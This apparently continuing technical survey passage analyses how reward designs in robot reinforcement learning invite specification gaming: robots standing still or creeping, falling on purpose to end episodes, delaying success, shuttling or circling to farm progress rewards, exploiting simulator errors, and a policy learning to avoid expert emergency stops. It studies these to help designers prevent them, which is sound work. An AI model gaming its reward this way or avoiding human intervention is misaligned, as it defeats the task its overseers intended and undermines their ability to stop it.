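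The formula removes the incentive to go as fast as possible, but it reopens two of the gaps in the table. The reward never goes below zero, so a robot that moves the wrong way only misses out on reward. If the command is 1 m/s forward, a robot that shuttles back and forth at that speed earns 1 on each forward leg and almost 0 on each backward leg, so it averages about half the maximum with no net displacement. Designers also usually define the command in the robot's own frame, as *ReACT* (2026) does for humanoids carrying uneven loads, so the turning term has to rule out circling. With the weights that Rudin and colleagues used and a turning command of zero, a robot on the 0.5 m circle loses the whole turning reward but keeps the velocity reward, which is two-thirds of the total tracking reward.

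Standing still is the more serious problem. A motionless robot has an error equal to the command, so with a command of 0.2 m/s it receives exp(−0.04/0.25) = 0.85 of the maximum reward. The fraction is 0.96 at 0.1 m/s, 0.37 at 0.5 m/s and 0.02 at 1 m/s. Suppose an attempt to walk either succeeds and earns 1 per step or ends in a fall and earns nothing. By the break-even formula for grasping, trying to walk at 0.2 m/s then earns more than standing only if more than 85% of attempts succeed, while at 1 m/s a 2% success rate is enough. At 0.2 m/s, even a robot that never falls earns more by standing if walking adds more than 0.15 per step in penalties for effort and jerky movement.

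Training with a wide range of commands does not remove this incentive, because the policy observes the command. It can walk when the command is fast and stand when it is slow, and the average reward will still look good. Many designers also give a bonus for each time step the robot stays upright, which strengthens the incentive to stand.

On hardware, a small humanoid in *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) responded to changes in commanded velocity with smaller changes in its own, and on rough ground it often slowed down or stepped away from ledges, sometimes ignoring the command. The paper attributes this to the policy prioritizing fall avoidance over command tracking. An owner may want that near a ledge, but a reward that gives slow movement a high score would produce the same behavior, and nobody varied the reward to separate the two explanations.

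### Standing still and creeping forward

One direct fix is to make the tolerance depend on the command. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) divides the squared error by 0.25 times the squared command, where Rudin and colleagues divide by a constant 0.25. A motionless robot then earns exp(−4), or about 0.02, at any nonzero commanded speed. The formula is undefined when the command is zero, so a robot that must also learn to stand still on command needs a separate rule for that case.

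Bohlinger and Peters add a second term that rewards acceleration. It is proportional to a(2g − a), where a is the robot's acceleration and g is the acceleration it needs to reach the target speed, both smoothed over about a quarter of a second. The term is greatest when a equals g and zero when the robot stands still. If g stays constant, the values of a(2g − a) for speeding up and then slowing down equally add up to −2a², so the term penalizes rocking on the spot.

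Two simulated humanoids trained this way learned to walk after 12 to 14 minutes of data and reached 0.48 m/s against a command of 0.5 m/s. Bohlinger and Peters compared different motor settings and training methods but not different rewards, so the result shows that this reward can work, but not that it prevents standing still better than the usual one. The robot cannot measure its speed directly and estimates it by adding up accelerometer readings over time. Those readings are perfect in simulation, but on hardware a constant error of 0.05 m/s² would build up to a speed error of 0.5 m/s within ten seconds, and a motionless robot could then collect the reward for holding its speed. Bohlinger and Peters expect sensor errors to accumulate in this reward term.

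The flat top of the usual curve causes the opposite problem when the command is zero. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid with the same constant of 0.25 and found that it crept forward whenever it should have stood still. Drifting at 0.2 m/s still earned 0.85. Near zero, drifting at speed v loses only about 4v² of reward. If slow stepping helps the robot balance, that benefit grows in proportion to v and exceeds the loss at low speeds. For instance, a benefit of 0.4 per m/s makes a drift of 0.05 m/s the best choice.

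Bora's fix subtracts 1.5 times the speed from the reward whenever the command is zero. Because this penalty is linear in speed, standing still is at least a local optimum as long as the benefit of drifting is below 1.5 per m/s. Measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. The evidence comes from one training run in simulation, but the argument depends only on the shape of the curve, so it applies wherever designers use that curve.

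Other papers treat standing as a separate task. *FORGE* (2026) rewards full ground contact and penalises motion when the command is close to zero, and *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) switches to different targets and reward shapes. These rules need a threshold, and a badly chosen one makes the original problem worse. *BeamDojo* (2025), which trains humanoids to cross narrow footholds, applies a small "stand still" penalty to joint angles when the squared command is below 0.1. Taken as printed, that covers commands up to 0.32 m/s. A robot told to walk at 0.2 m/s would receive a reward of 0.85 for standing still and an extra penalty for bending its legs.

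### Stepping on the spot and slipping feet

To get longer strides, Rudin and colleagues also reward the time each foot spends in the air beyond half a second. This reward doesn't depend on the body's movement, so a robot can also earn it by marching on the spot. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports a related effect in a four-legged robot, which swung each leg for longer at low speeds. The paper's likely explanation is that the policy was maximising its air-time reward while keeping the timing even enough to avoid another penalty. The obvious fix is to reward air time only when the robot is also covering the commanded distance. Removing the reward altogether can leave a robot that doesn't step at all. When Rudin and colleagues moved their method to Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would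 walk.

Feet can also slide. Rudin and colleagues' nine reward terms include penalties for collisions, motor torque and sudden movements, but none for a foot that moves while it is on the ground. They note that some policies dragged a leg, which they corrected by adjusting the reward weights. If the simulator supplies the robot's true velocity, a robot that drags a leg still has to travel to earn the velocity reward. A real robot often estimates its velocity from the motion of its legs by assuming that a planted foot stays still. If the foot slips, the estimate includes movement that did not happen, as it does when a wheel spins in place.

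Penalizing each foot's horizontal speed while it touches the ground discourages slipping. But a motionless robot never slips, so the penalty also favours standing still, much as contact penalties favour hovering. Varying the floor's friction avoids that side effect. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, so a gait that relies on sliding over one surface does badly on the others.

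### Robots that travel in the wrong posture

Some robots cover the ground exactly as the reward specifies but still look wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers who searched for as many different humanoid gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the floor. When the researchers removed the usual rule that ends an episode if the torso drops too low, the humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. In an earlier experiment, a six-legged robot turned upside down and moved quickly without using its feet.

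These robots do travel, so correcting the velocity term won't stop the behavior. The designer has to add the missing posture requirement. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) ends the episode whenever any part of the robot other than a foot touches the ground, partly to prevent the exploitation of "non-upright behaviors". This works only if the reward lost by ending the episode exceeds the penalties avoided.

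A simulated robot can also cover distance by exploiting an error in the simulator, and any measure of distance would count this as success. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots evolved in a program that used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures shrank to a few cells, and the long steps let their undersides sink into the floor before the program detected the overlap. The program then pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate rapidly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact, set a minimum body size and changed how the program chose its time steps.

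### Measuring displacement directly

Instead of velocity, a designer can reward or check position, for example with *net displacement over a window*, the straight-line distance between the robot's current position and its position W seconds ago. Short windows don't help much. With a one-second window, a robot on the 0.5 m circle still earns 84% as much as one that walks straight, and a robot that walks 5 seconds out and 5 seconds back earns 94%. A ten-second window cuts these to 5% and zero. But the longer window makes learning harder, because the reward depends on what the robot did up to ten seconds earlier and can't be predicted without the robot's old position. Net displacement would also still count the fall of a tall creature in full.

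The example robot's task is to reach a fixed marker, so its reward can be based on its distance from that marker. If the reward is the change in closeness at each step, as in the similar fix for the arm, pacing and circling earn nothing overall. The marker must be far enough away that one fall or lunge covers little of the distance. If a wall is in the way, the robot loses reward at first because it must move away from the marker to get around the wall.

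A robot that follows velocity commands has no fixed marker, and net displacement can be the wrong test. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) evaluates tracking by commanding a circle of 0.6 m radius, so a robot that tracks perfectly ends where it started. The designer can instead use a moving marker that travels exactly as commanded. A robot that stands still under a command of 0.2 m/s is 2 m behind the marker after ten seconds. If the reward is exp(−(gap in metres)²/0.25), standing still earns an average of 0.22 over that time, compared with 0.85 for the velocity version. The drawbacks are that the robot needs a reliable estimate of its position and has to hurry to catch up after a shove.

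Displacement can also be used to measure success without changing the reward. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) counts a trial as successful only if the robot walks off the edge of its test terrain before the episode ends, and separates robots that got stuck from those that hit something. Rudin and colleagues build a similar check into training. Robots that walk off their 8 m square of terrain move to harder ground, and those that cover less than half the commanded distance move to easier ground. In a 20-second episode with a command of 0.2 m/s, a robot that stands still earns 85% of the velocity reward but is moved down a level. The demotion doesn't change the reward for standing still, but the problem would be visible in the record of levels.

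Rewarding displacement per unit of energy penalises thrashing and spinning wheels, but because the reward is a ratio, it also favours doing almost nothing. Suppose a robot can use 2,000 joules to walk 10 m, or 1 joule to tip itself over and land 1 m away. Walking scores 0.005 m per joule and falling scores 1, which is 200 times as much. Subtracting an energy penalty from the distance is safer. With a penalty of 0.001 per joule, walking scores 8 and falling about 1. If the penalty rises above about 0.0045 per joule, however, falling again scores higher than walking.

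## Reward for ending an episode early, or for never finishing

A robot's episode usually ends when it falls, and in many tasks also when it succeeds. The robot collects no reward after that. Ending the episode therefore raises its total reward if the rewards it would otherwise have collected add up to less than zero, and lowers it if they add up to more than zero, even when the robot has succeeded. Whether the robot gains more by stopping early or by continuing thus depends on the sign of the average reward per step.

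### Costs that make falling pay

Designers often charge a robot for every step so that it doesn't dawdle. Suppose the walking robot pays 1 per step, needs 60 steps to reach the marker and then receives a bonus B. If it falls at the first step, it pays 1 and the episode is over. If it walks, it pays

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁵⁹ = (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 45.3.

The bonus B comes after those 60 steps, so at the start it is worth 0.99⁶⁰ × B = 0.547B. Walking beats falling only if 0.547B − 45.3 > −1, which requires a bonus above about 81, so with a bonus of 50 the best policy is to fall over at once.

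An arm penalized for time and effort can limit its total penalty by ending the episode quickly in any available way. For example, it can knock the cube off the table or move its hand out of the workspace, if the designer has made those states terminal.

The figure of 81 assumes that the walk always succeeds. If the bonus is 100 and a failed attempt ends in a fall at step 30, the robot must succeed in 71% of its attempts before walking earns more than an immediate fall.

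Early in training, a clumsy robot incurs larger penalties for collisions and jerky movement than a skilled one, so its total reward can be negative even if a trained policy would receive a positive one. *HuMBLE* (2026), which uses recordings of human motion to teach robots to move, adds a constant "survival" reward at each step to keep the total positive and discourage early endings.

### Bonuses that make success a loss

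Now suppose the arm earns 1 per step for staying close to the cube, and a successful lift earns a bonus B and ends the episode. Lifting after 50 steps earns 39.5 for closeness plus 0.99⁵⁰ × B = 0.605B. Waiting out all 200 steps earns 86.6, so finishing is better only if B exceeds about 78. Unlike the incentive to hover because grasps fail, this one affects even an arm that never drops anything.

A bonus just above 78 still doesn't make the arm finish promptly. Each step of delay earns another 1 and reduces the value of the bonus by 1%, so delay increases the return whenever the bonus is below 100. With a bonus of 90, lifting after 50 steps returns 94, never lifting returns 87, and lifting at the last possible moment returns 99. In general, if a robot earns r per step while it waits, finishing promptly gives a higher return than waiting only if the bonus exceeds r / (1 − γ).

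*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated grid world where the learner had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A language model had written a reward that included 0.02 for every forward step. The learner walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 per step is worth up to 2 if it continues indefinitely, so even a very small step reward can compete with a goal reward of about 2.

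### Adding the same number to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward changes the return of every policy by c / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 the change is 100c, and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the task can end after T steps, the change is c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ), which is larger in magnitude for longer episodes. The constant then rewards the agent for staying in the episode, or penalizes it for staying if c is negative.

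The next table takes the walking robot with a goal bonus of 50 and changes only the constant.

| Reward per step | Fall at the first step | Reach the marker after 60 steps | Stand for 200 steps | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −17.9 | −86.6 | Fall |
| 0 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 | Walk |
| +1 | 1 | 72.6 | 86.6 | Stand |

A designer can shift every reward by the same constant without noticing, for example by using a training program that subtracts the average reward from each one. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, by contrast, is safe.

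### Alive bonuses in the standard walking tasks

The most widely used walking benchmarks contain such a constant. They run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and several give an *alive bonus* at each step until the robot falls. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* gives the current formula for a simulated human figure. The figure receives 5 per step while its torso is between 1 and 2 m high, plus 1.25 times its forward speed in metres per second, minus penalties for large actions and contact forces. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds.

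Ignoring penalties, the humanoid earns 6.25 per step for walking at 1 m/s and 5 for standing still, or 80% as much. It would have to run at 4 m/s for speed to contribute as much reward as the bonus. If a failed attempt to walk at 1 m/s means an immediate fall, trying to walk has a higher expected reward than standing still only when more than 80% of attempts succeed.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used a method that makes random changes to a policy's parameters and moves towards the changes that score well. With the alive bonus in place, the method found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues explain that the bonus discourages trying policies that fall early, though a robot has to go through such policies to discover walking. They subtracted the bonus during training and restored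 it for evaluation. *ClipUp* (2020), which used a related search method on two of the same robots, reports the same problem and remedy.

However, standing still earned just under 5,000 under this reward, while the best humanoid that Mania and colleagues trained averaged 11,600 with the bonus included. The reward therefore ranked the two behaviours correctly, but the search had settled on standing still, a local optimum. Removing the bonus helped exploration.

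The bonus also distorts comparisons between methods. Researchers often report how many episodes a method needs to reach a given score, and Mania and colleagues note that earlier work on the humanoid used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280. A motionless humanoid passes 2,500 in half an episode. Under the current formula, reaching 5,280 requires an average speed of only 0.22 m/s before penalties.

Removing the bonus can also make learning worse. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker ten times each with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, then compared the results without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the walker had too much trouble finding a basic gait and got stuck falling forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

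The learning method probably explains the difference from Mania and colleagues' result. Their policies did not act randomly, so standing still was easy. They suggest that designers introduced the bonus for policies whose random actions keep the robot constantly moving, so that staying upright takes some skill. Reda and colleagues found that the type of motor command also mattered. When the policy chose target joint angles instead of torques, it could stand by holding one fixed set of angles, and it got stuck standing still more often.

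A robot can also receive a bonus for staying upright after it has fallen. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, earlier versions gave this bonus at every step, whether or not the robot had fallen, and correcting the error made learning faster. Because a fall ends the episode by default, the error added only one extra bonus, on the final step.

### Reward bias in imitation learning

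The same incentive can arise when nobody has written a reward. In *adversarial imitation learning*, a neural network called a discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's movements from the robot's. It gives each movement a score D between 0 and 1, which is high if the movement looks like the expert's. The robot's reward increases with D. The usual software gives a reward of zero after the episode ends.

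Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the choice of function can matter more than what the discriminator has learned:

| Reward | Possible values | Resulting incentive |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Keep the episode going |
| log D | Never positive | End the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either sign, but mostly negative early in training | End the episode, at least at first |

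The third reward is negative at first because an untrained robot behaves very differently from the expert, so D is low. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that robots trained with this reward commonly learn to end the episode early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert.

They illustrate the first reward with a task of three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. For this second policy, an ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2 and D = 2/3 for the move to the goal. It gives D close to 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. Using logarithms to base 10, the rewards are 0.301, 0.477 and 0, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the returns are:

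- expert: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77
- policy with a loop: 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06

The loop earns 37% more reward than the expert behaviour the agent is supposed to copy. The expert would earn more only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were below 0.0096, about a thirtieth of its actual value.

Two experiments support the argument. In the first, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and output D = 0.5 for every movement. The hopper therefore received the same positive reward at each step until it fell. It scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score, and beat a policy trained to copy the demonstrations directly. The hopper's official score includes a bonus for staying alive, so much of that 1,000 may come from staying upright. A good score on such a task is weak evidence that an imitation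 method has learned from the expert.

The second experiment used a simulated Kuka arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People provided 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and controller. With the reward that is never negative, the arm completely failed to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. It learned quickly once Kostrikov and colleagues extended the discriminator to cover the time after the episode ended.

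Their fix treats the end of an episode as an *absorbing state*, which the robot never leaves. They mark this state with an extra input and let the discriminator learn a reward for it from both the expert's episodes and the robot's. If the expert finishes quickly, the learned reward encourages the robot to finish too. In principle, the total value of staying in this state for ever is γ / (1 − γ) times the learned reward, but they found that calculating it this way was much less stable than learning the value step by step.

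### Time limits treated as terminal states

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* shows how the mistake of treating a time limit as a terminal state affects a robot that can't observe the clock. If the robot stays in one place for a whole 200-step episode, it appears to face a 1 in 200 chance at each step that all future reward will end. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 per step then looks worth 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.995) = 67 instead of 100.

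Correcting the mistake therefore also raises the bonus needed for the arm to finish rather than wait beside its cube, from 67 to 100. A bonus of 80 was large enough before the correction but is too small after it. When rewards are negative, the correction helps, because it lowers the estimated return from waiting.

The paper recommends this correction only when the time limit exists to give the robot varied practice. If the limit is part of the task, the policy needs the remaining time as an input instead. In a small grid example, episodes lasted three steps, each move gave a reward of -1, and the two goals gave rewards of 50 and 20. The standard learner always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there. With the remaining time as an input, it stayed put when both goals were out of reach. When the algorithm estimated the reward beyond the time limit, the learner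 headed for the goal with the reward of 50.

A simulated hopper that could observe the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode, which gained distance but would have led to a fall soon afterwards. A hopper trained on 200-step episodes, with correct estimates at the time limit, kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When the hopper could not observe the time and rewards were not discounted, the standard algorithm taught it to stay in place and collect its alive bonus.

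Reda and colleagues found that the same correction significantly improved results with a different algorithm, especially for two robots that often reach the time limit. The mistake was nevertheless widespread. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a standard algorithm, handled time limits correctly.

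The same reasoning applies to other endings that are not part of the task. The Farama Foundation counts leaving a permitted area as truncation, since the boundary is usually a physical restriction. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines a policy that an expert can halt with an emergency stop. When the algorithm treated a stop as a terminal state, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the added reward was always zero, because a stop cut off all the other reward the policy could collect. Ending the episode but still estimating the value of the next state fixed the problem.

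That remedy depends on how accurate the estimate is. If every episode stops at the boundary, the robot never experiences what happens beyond it, so training has little data to correct an estimate that is too high. *ReBound* (2026), on learning to drive fast, addresses the cut-off after a collision by carrying the estimate across the reset. If recovery takes 20 steps, the car loses 18% of the later reward (1 − 0.99²⁰) after a crash instead of all of it. This is more realistic for a car that can drive on, but it weakens the incentive not to crash.

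### Penalties for failure

Penalizing falls is the obvious way to stop a robot from falling on purpose. The table below uses the earlier example of a walking robot that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the marker, with failed attempts ending in a fall at step 30. The example assumes that even an untrained robot can stand still, as many four-legged robots can.

| Penalty for falling | Best alternative to walking | Success rate at which walking breaks even |
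|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fall at once (−1) | 71% |
| 50 | Fall at once (−51) | 17% |
| 100 | Stand still (−86.6) | 13% |
| 200 | Stand still (−86.6) | 48% |
| 500 | Stand still (−86.6) | 77% |

A moderate penalty for falling encourages walking because it makes an immediate fall unattractive, but if the penalty is very large, the robot learns not to move. Designers tend to choose large penalties because falls damage hardware, and an untrained robot falls in most of its attempts to walk.

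In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a legged robot's policy trained from scratch tended to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams, and with the usual velocity-tracking reward alone it never crossed them. The paper adds a bonus whenever the robot's forward speed is within a band around the commanded speed. Many designers would instead reward the robot for approaching a goal position, but this robot had no way to track its position.

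*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a riskier approach with a car-like robot that must get out of a dead end. The robot earns 500 for escaping and loses 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash. To discourage freezing, it also receives the absolute values of its speed and turning rate as a reward at every step. It can collect this reward as readily by shuttling back and forth as by escaping. With a discount factor of 0.99, though, the movement reward would have to average more than 5 per step to outweigh the 500 for escaping, so the weights limit the risk.

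A step cost can also push a robot to start moving, as in *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023), which penalizes every time step until the robot is close to its target. On its own, this penalty would give the robot an incentive to fall and end the episode early, so the reward also penalizes falls.

The penalty need not be a separate term. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ends the episode after a fall and gives zero reward for the time that remained. This discourages falling only if the lost rewards would have been positive. The reward for the final step also varies. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists three simulated robots. On failure, one loses 1, one receives nothing, and one still receives its alive bonus of 1, minus that step's penalties.

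### Giving the time after the ending a value

A designer can also remove the advantage of ending an episode early by putting the fallen robot in an absorbing state where it still receives the penalty of 1 per step. A fall at the first step then leads to a total discounted penalty of 86.6 over the 200 steps, the same as standing still, so trying to walk can only help, whatever the success rate. But this reward makes falling no worse than standing, so a designer who wants to protect the hardware must again add a penalty for falling.

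Fixed-length episodes have the same effect without any extra bookkeeping, since the simulation keeps running after a fall. But they waste practice. According to *DeepMimic*, without early endings, most of the early training data shows characters struggling on the ground. The robot may also learn to move along the ground, like the humanoid that pushed itself along on its hips.

Continuing an episode after the robot succeeds can improve its behaviour. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated humanoid that only had to reach a target lunged at it at full speed and collapsed when it got there. When the task also required it to stay at the target, it slowed down on the approach and kept its balance.

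Fixed-length episodes can create a new incentive to wait if the main reward comes only at the end. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) explains this problem for a legged robot that is penalized while it walks and rewarded for being at the target in the final part of the episode. Because later penalties are discounted, the robot can reduce its total penalty by starting late and still get the same final reward. If the walk takes 60 steps with a penalty of 1 per step, and standing has no penalty, the discounted total is 45.3 when the robot starts at once and 11.1 when it starts at step 140. The paper adds a penalty for stalling.

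Another fix is to keep the reward at every step at or above zero, as *SafeExplorer* describes for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot then can't increase its total reward by ending an episode early. But all behaviours that would have scored below zero now score the same, so a clumsy robot gets no extra reward for improving slightly. The remaining rewards are all positive, so the robot again has an incentive to delay success.

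To counter that incentive, the designer can end the episode on success and give the arm the reward it would have earned by waiting, plus a smaller bonus for the lift. If the arm lifts the cube with 150 steps left, it receives 77.9 plus the bonus. Its return is then 86.6 plus the discounted bonus, so any positive bonus makes an earlier lift better than a later one. The reward for success shrinks as the episode runs out, so the algorithm can predict it accurately only if the remaining time is one of its inputs. The designer could instead give a fixed reward of 100 and estimate future reward correctly at the time limit. Both versions attach a large reward to a single success check, so an arm that can trigger the success signal for an instant, for example by flicking the cube upwards, receives the reward for holding it until the end.

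## Reward for progress earned by moving back and forth

If a robot gains reward for approaching its target but loses none for retreating, it can collect more reward by moving back and forth over the same ground. Subtracting as much reward for retreating as the robot gains for approaching removes this incentive. The back-and-forth movement is an example of a *reward cycle*, a repeatable sequence of states that returns to its start and yields a positive total reward. Bonuses that a robot can collect more than once, such as a reward for each new grasp, also create reward cycles.

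Designers have understandable reasons for leaving out the penalty for moving away from the goal. A robot sometimes has to back away to get around an obstacle. An untrained robot also retreats so often that, with the penalty, it could earn more reward by falling early and ending the episode than by continuing.

### How much a loop pays

Let c be the robot's closeness to its marker, for example minus the distance in metres, and let the reward at each step be

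max(0, c(next) − c(now)).

Take any loop that brings the robot back to where it began. Let U be the sum of all the increases in closeness along the way and D the sum of all the decreases. Closeness ends at its starting value, so U = D. The *total variation* of closeness counts every change as positive, which makes it U + D, or 2U. The reward pays U and ignores D, so

reward per loop = U = ½ × total variation of closeness.

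If a robot is rewarded for moving closer to a target but not penalized for moving away, it earns a positive total reward on every loop in which its distance to the target changes. Replacing distance with a curve such as 1 − tanh(10d) changes the size of that total but not its sign.

Suppose the walking robot starts 2 m from its marker and covers 5 cm per step. If it alternates one step forward with one step back for 200 steps, it is rewarded for 5 cm of progress 100 times, or 5 m in total. Walking to the marker takes 40 steps, earns 2 m and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 2.18 for moving back and forth and 1.66 for walking to the marker.

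Shuttling earns half as much per step as walking towards the marker, but the robot can keep shuttling after the walk would have ended. As with the arm that waited beside its cube, a large enough bonus for finishing removes the incentive to delay. Each forward-and-back pair earns 0.05 and takes two steps, so the bonus must exceed about 0.05 / (1 − 0.99²) = 2.5. If the designer multiplies the progress term by 100 to make it stand out among the other terms, the bonus must exceed about 250.

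A penalty for every step also works if it is large enough. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example in which each move has a penalty of 1, reaching the goal earns 100 and the designer adds 3 for each move towards it. One move forward and one back then earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting or a time limit, enough repetitions earn more than reaching the goal, however large the goal's reward. The walking robot would need a penalty of more than 0.025 per step to make the net reward for shuttling negative, and a larger one if it learned to take longer strides.

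Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tested such a reward on a 20 × 20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The goal was in the bottom right corner, and they added 1 for every move right or down. They trained the learner 50 times for 100 episodes each. Its performance got worse with practice as it discovered that it could keep earning reward by moving in a loop. At their discount factor of 0.99, alternating right and left moves is worth up to 50, while the direct route earns about 32 plus the reward for the goal. Their rule also rewards choosing to move right or down, whether or not the learner actually moves, so if the grid allows it, a learner at the right-hand edge could earn 1 per step by pushing against the edge.

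A reward cycle does less harm when the task is to keep going. Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained a learner to balance a pole on a cart, with an extra 0.1 for moving the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned. This reward did less harm than the one on the grid, because collecting it repeatedly also kept the pole up. However, a policy that held the pole perfectly upright would have earned none of the extra reward.

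### The bicycle that circled its starting point

In the classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner first to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), a Danish article by Randløv (1998), describes the balancing stage. The learner could turn the handlebars or shift its weight, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

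For the second stage, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point, and that the reward function rewarded this. A bicycle can't stop or reverse without falling, so it moves back and forth relative to the goal by riding in a wide circle.

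If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, the formula above gives the reward for each lap. On a circle of radius r with the goal outside it, the distance to the goal rises and falls by 2r, so each lap counts as 2r of progress, which is 40 m for the smallest circles and 100 m for the largest. The bicycle travels 2πr per lap, so it gets about a third as much reward per metre as it would by riding straight to the goal, but it can keep circling until the episode ends.

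*Specification Gaming Examples*, the list of cases behind Krakovna and colleagues' article, describes the bicycle as circling the goal instead of the starting point. This small error makes the case hard to understand, because a bicycle moving in a perfect circle around the goal stays the same distance from it and earns no reward for progress.

Recent work on bicycle robots avoids the problem by not rewarding the robot for approaching a place, so circling earns no extra reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine rewards for balance, speed tracking and steering, and *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a robot for matching a commanded forward speed and turning rate. But a robot that rides in a wide circle also loses little reward. At 3 m/s, a circle of 20 m radius means turning at 0.15 radians per second, which loses only about 14% of the turning reward in *Bicycle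 Acrobatics* when the command is to go straight.

### Bonuses that pay again

A reward for touching a ball can produce a much tighter loop. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stay beside it and vibrate, touching it as fast as possible. The list credits the story to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which introduced potential-based shaping. The list doesn't specify the size of the reward, the number of runs or whether the robot was physical. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents the same behaviour only as something a learner might do. The story therefore illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence of how often it happens.

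The arithmetic is at least plausible. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and takes 150 steps to score, while a robot beside the ball can touch it every second step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the goal is worth 0.22 at the start, and the touches together are worth 43.5 times the bonus per touch. Ignoring the few touches needed to score, vibrating against the ball earns more reward than scoring once the bonus exceeds 0.005, or half a percent of the reward for a goal.

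A better-documented case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner trained on the game. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, but the boat turned in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players and more than it could have by finishing the course normally.

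Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat game's points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The boat could have gained reward by looping even if moving backward had lost it some points, because the game replaced the targets it hit. A robot can often reset its own target, for example by putting an object down so that it can pick it up again.

Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 each time it grasps a cube and 5 for placing the cube on a shelf. If the program counts a grasp whenever the cube is in the gripper but was not there at the previous step, the arm can earn the grasp reward repeatedly by releasing the cube and grasping it again. With a discount factor of 0.99, grasping the cube every 10 steps returns 8.2 over a 200-step episode, while grasping it once at step 10 and placing it on the shelf at step 30 returns 4.6.

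Any bonus for crossing a threshold has the same weakness. If the walking robot earns 1 each time it comes within 1 m of the marker, it can rock across that line and collect 1 every second step. Similarly, a pinball-playing agent in *Specification Gaming Examples* moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball kept passing back and forth over it. The designer could require the robot to retreat to 1.5 m before it can earn the bonus again. At 5 cm per step, that cuts the number of bonuses from about 100 per episode to about 10, but the robot can still collect reward by moving back and forth.

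### New ground and noisy measurements

A robot earns exploration rewards for places or experiences that are new to it, so these rewards depend on a record of what is new. *Incremental procedural and sensorimotor learning in cognitive humanoid robots* (2023), for instance, gives a humanoid a reward of 1 for each new item in its procedural memory. The robot can earn this kind of reward only once per item if the software keeps the item and matches later experiences to it. If the memory discards old items, or stores a slightly different sensor reading as a new one, the robot can earn the reward again by repeating itself.

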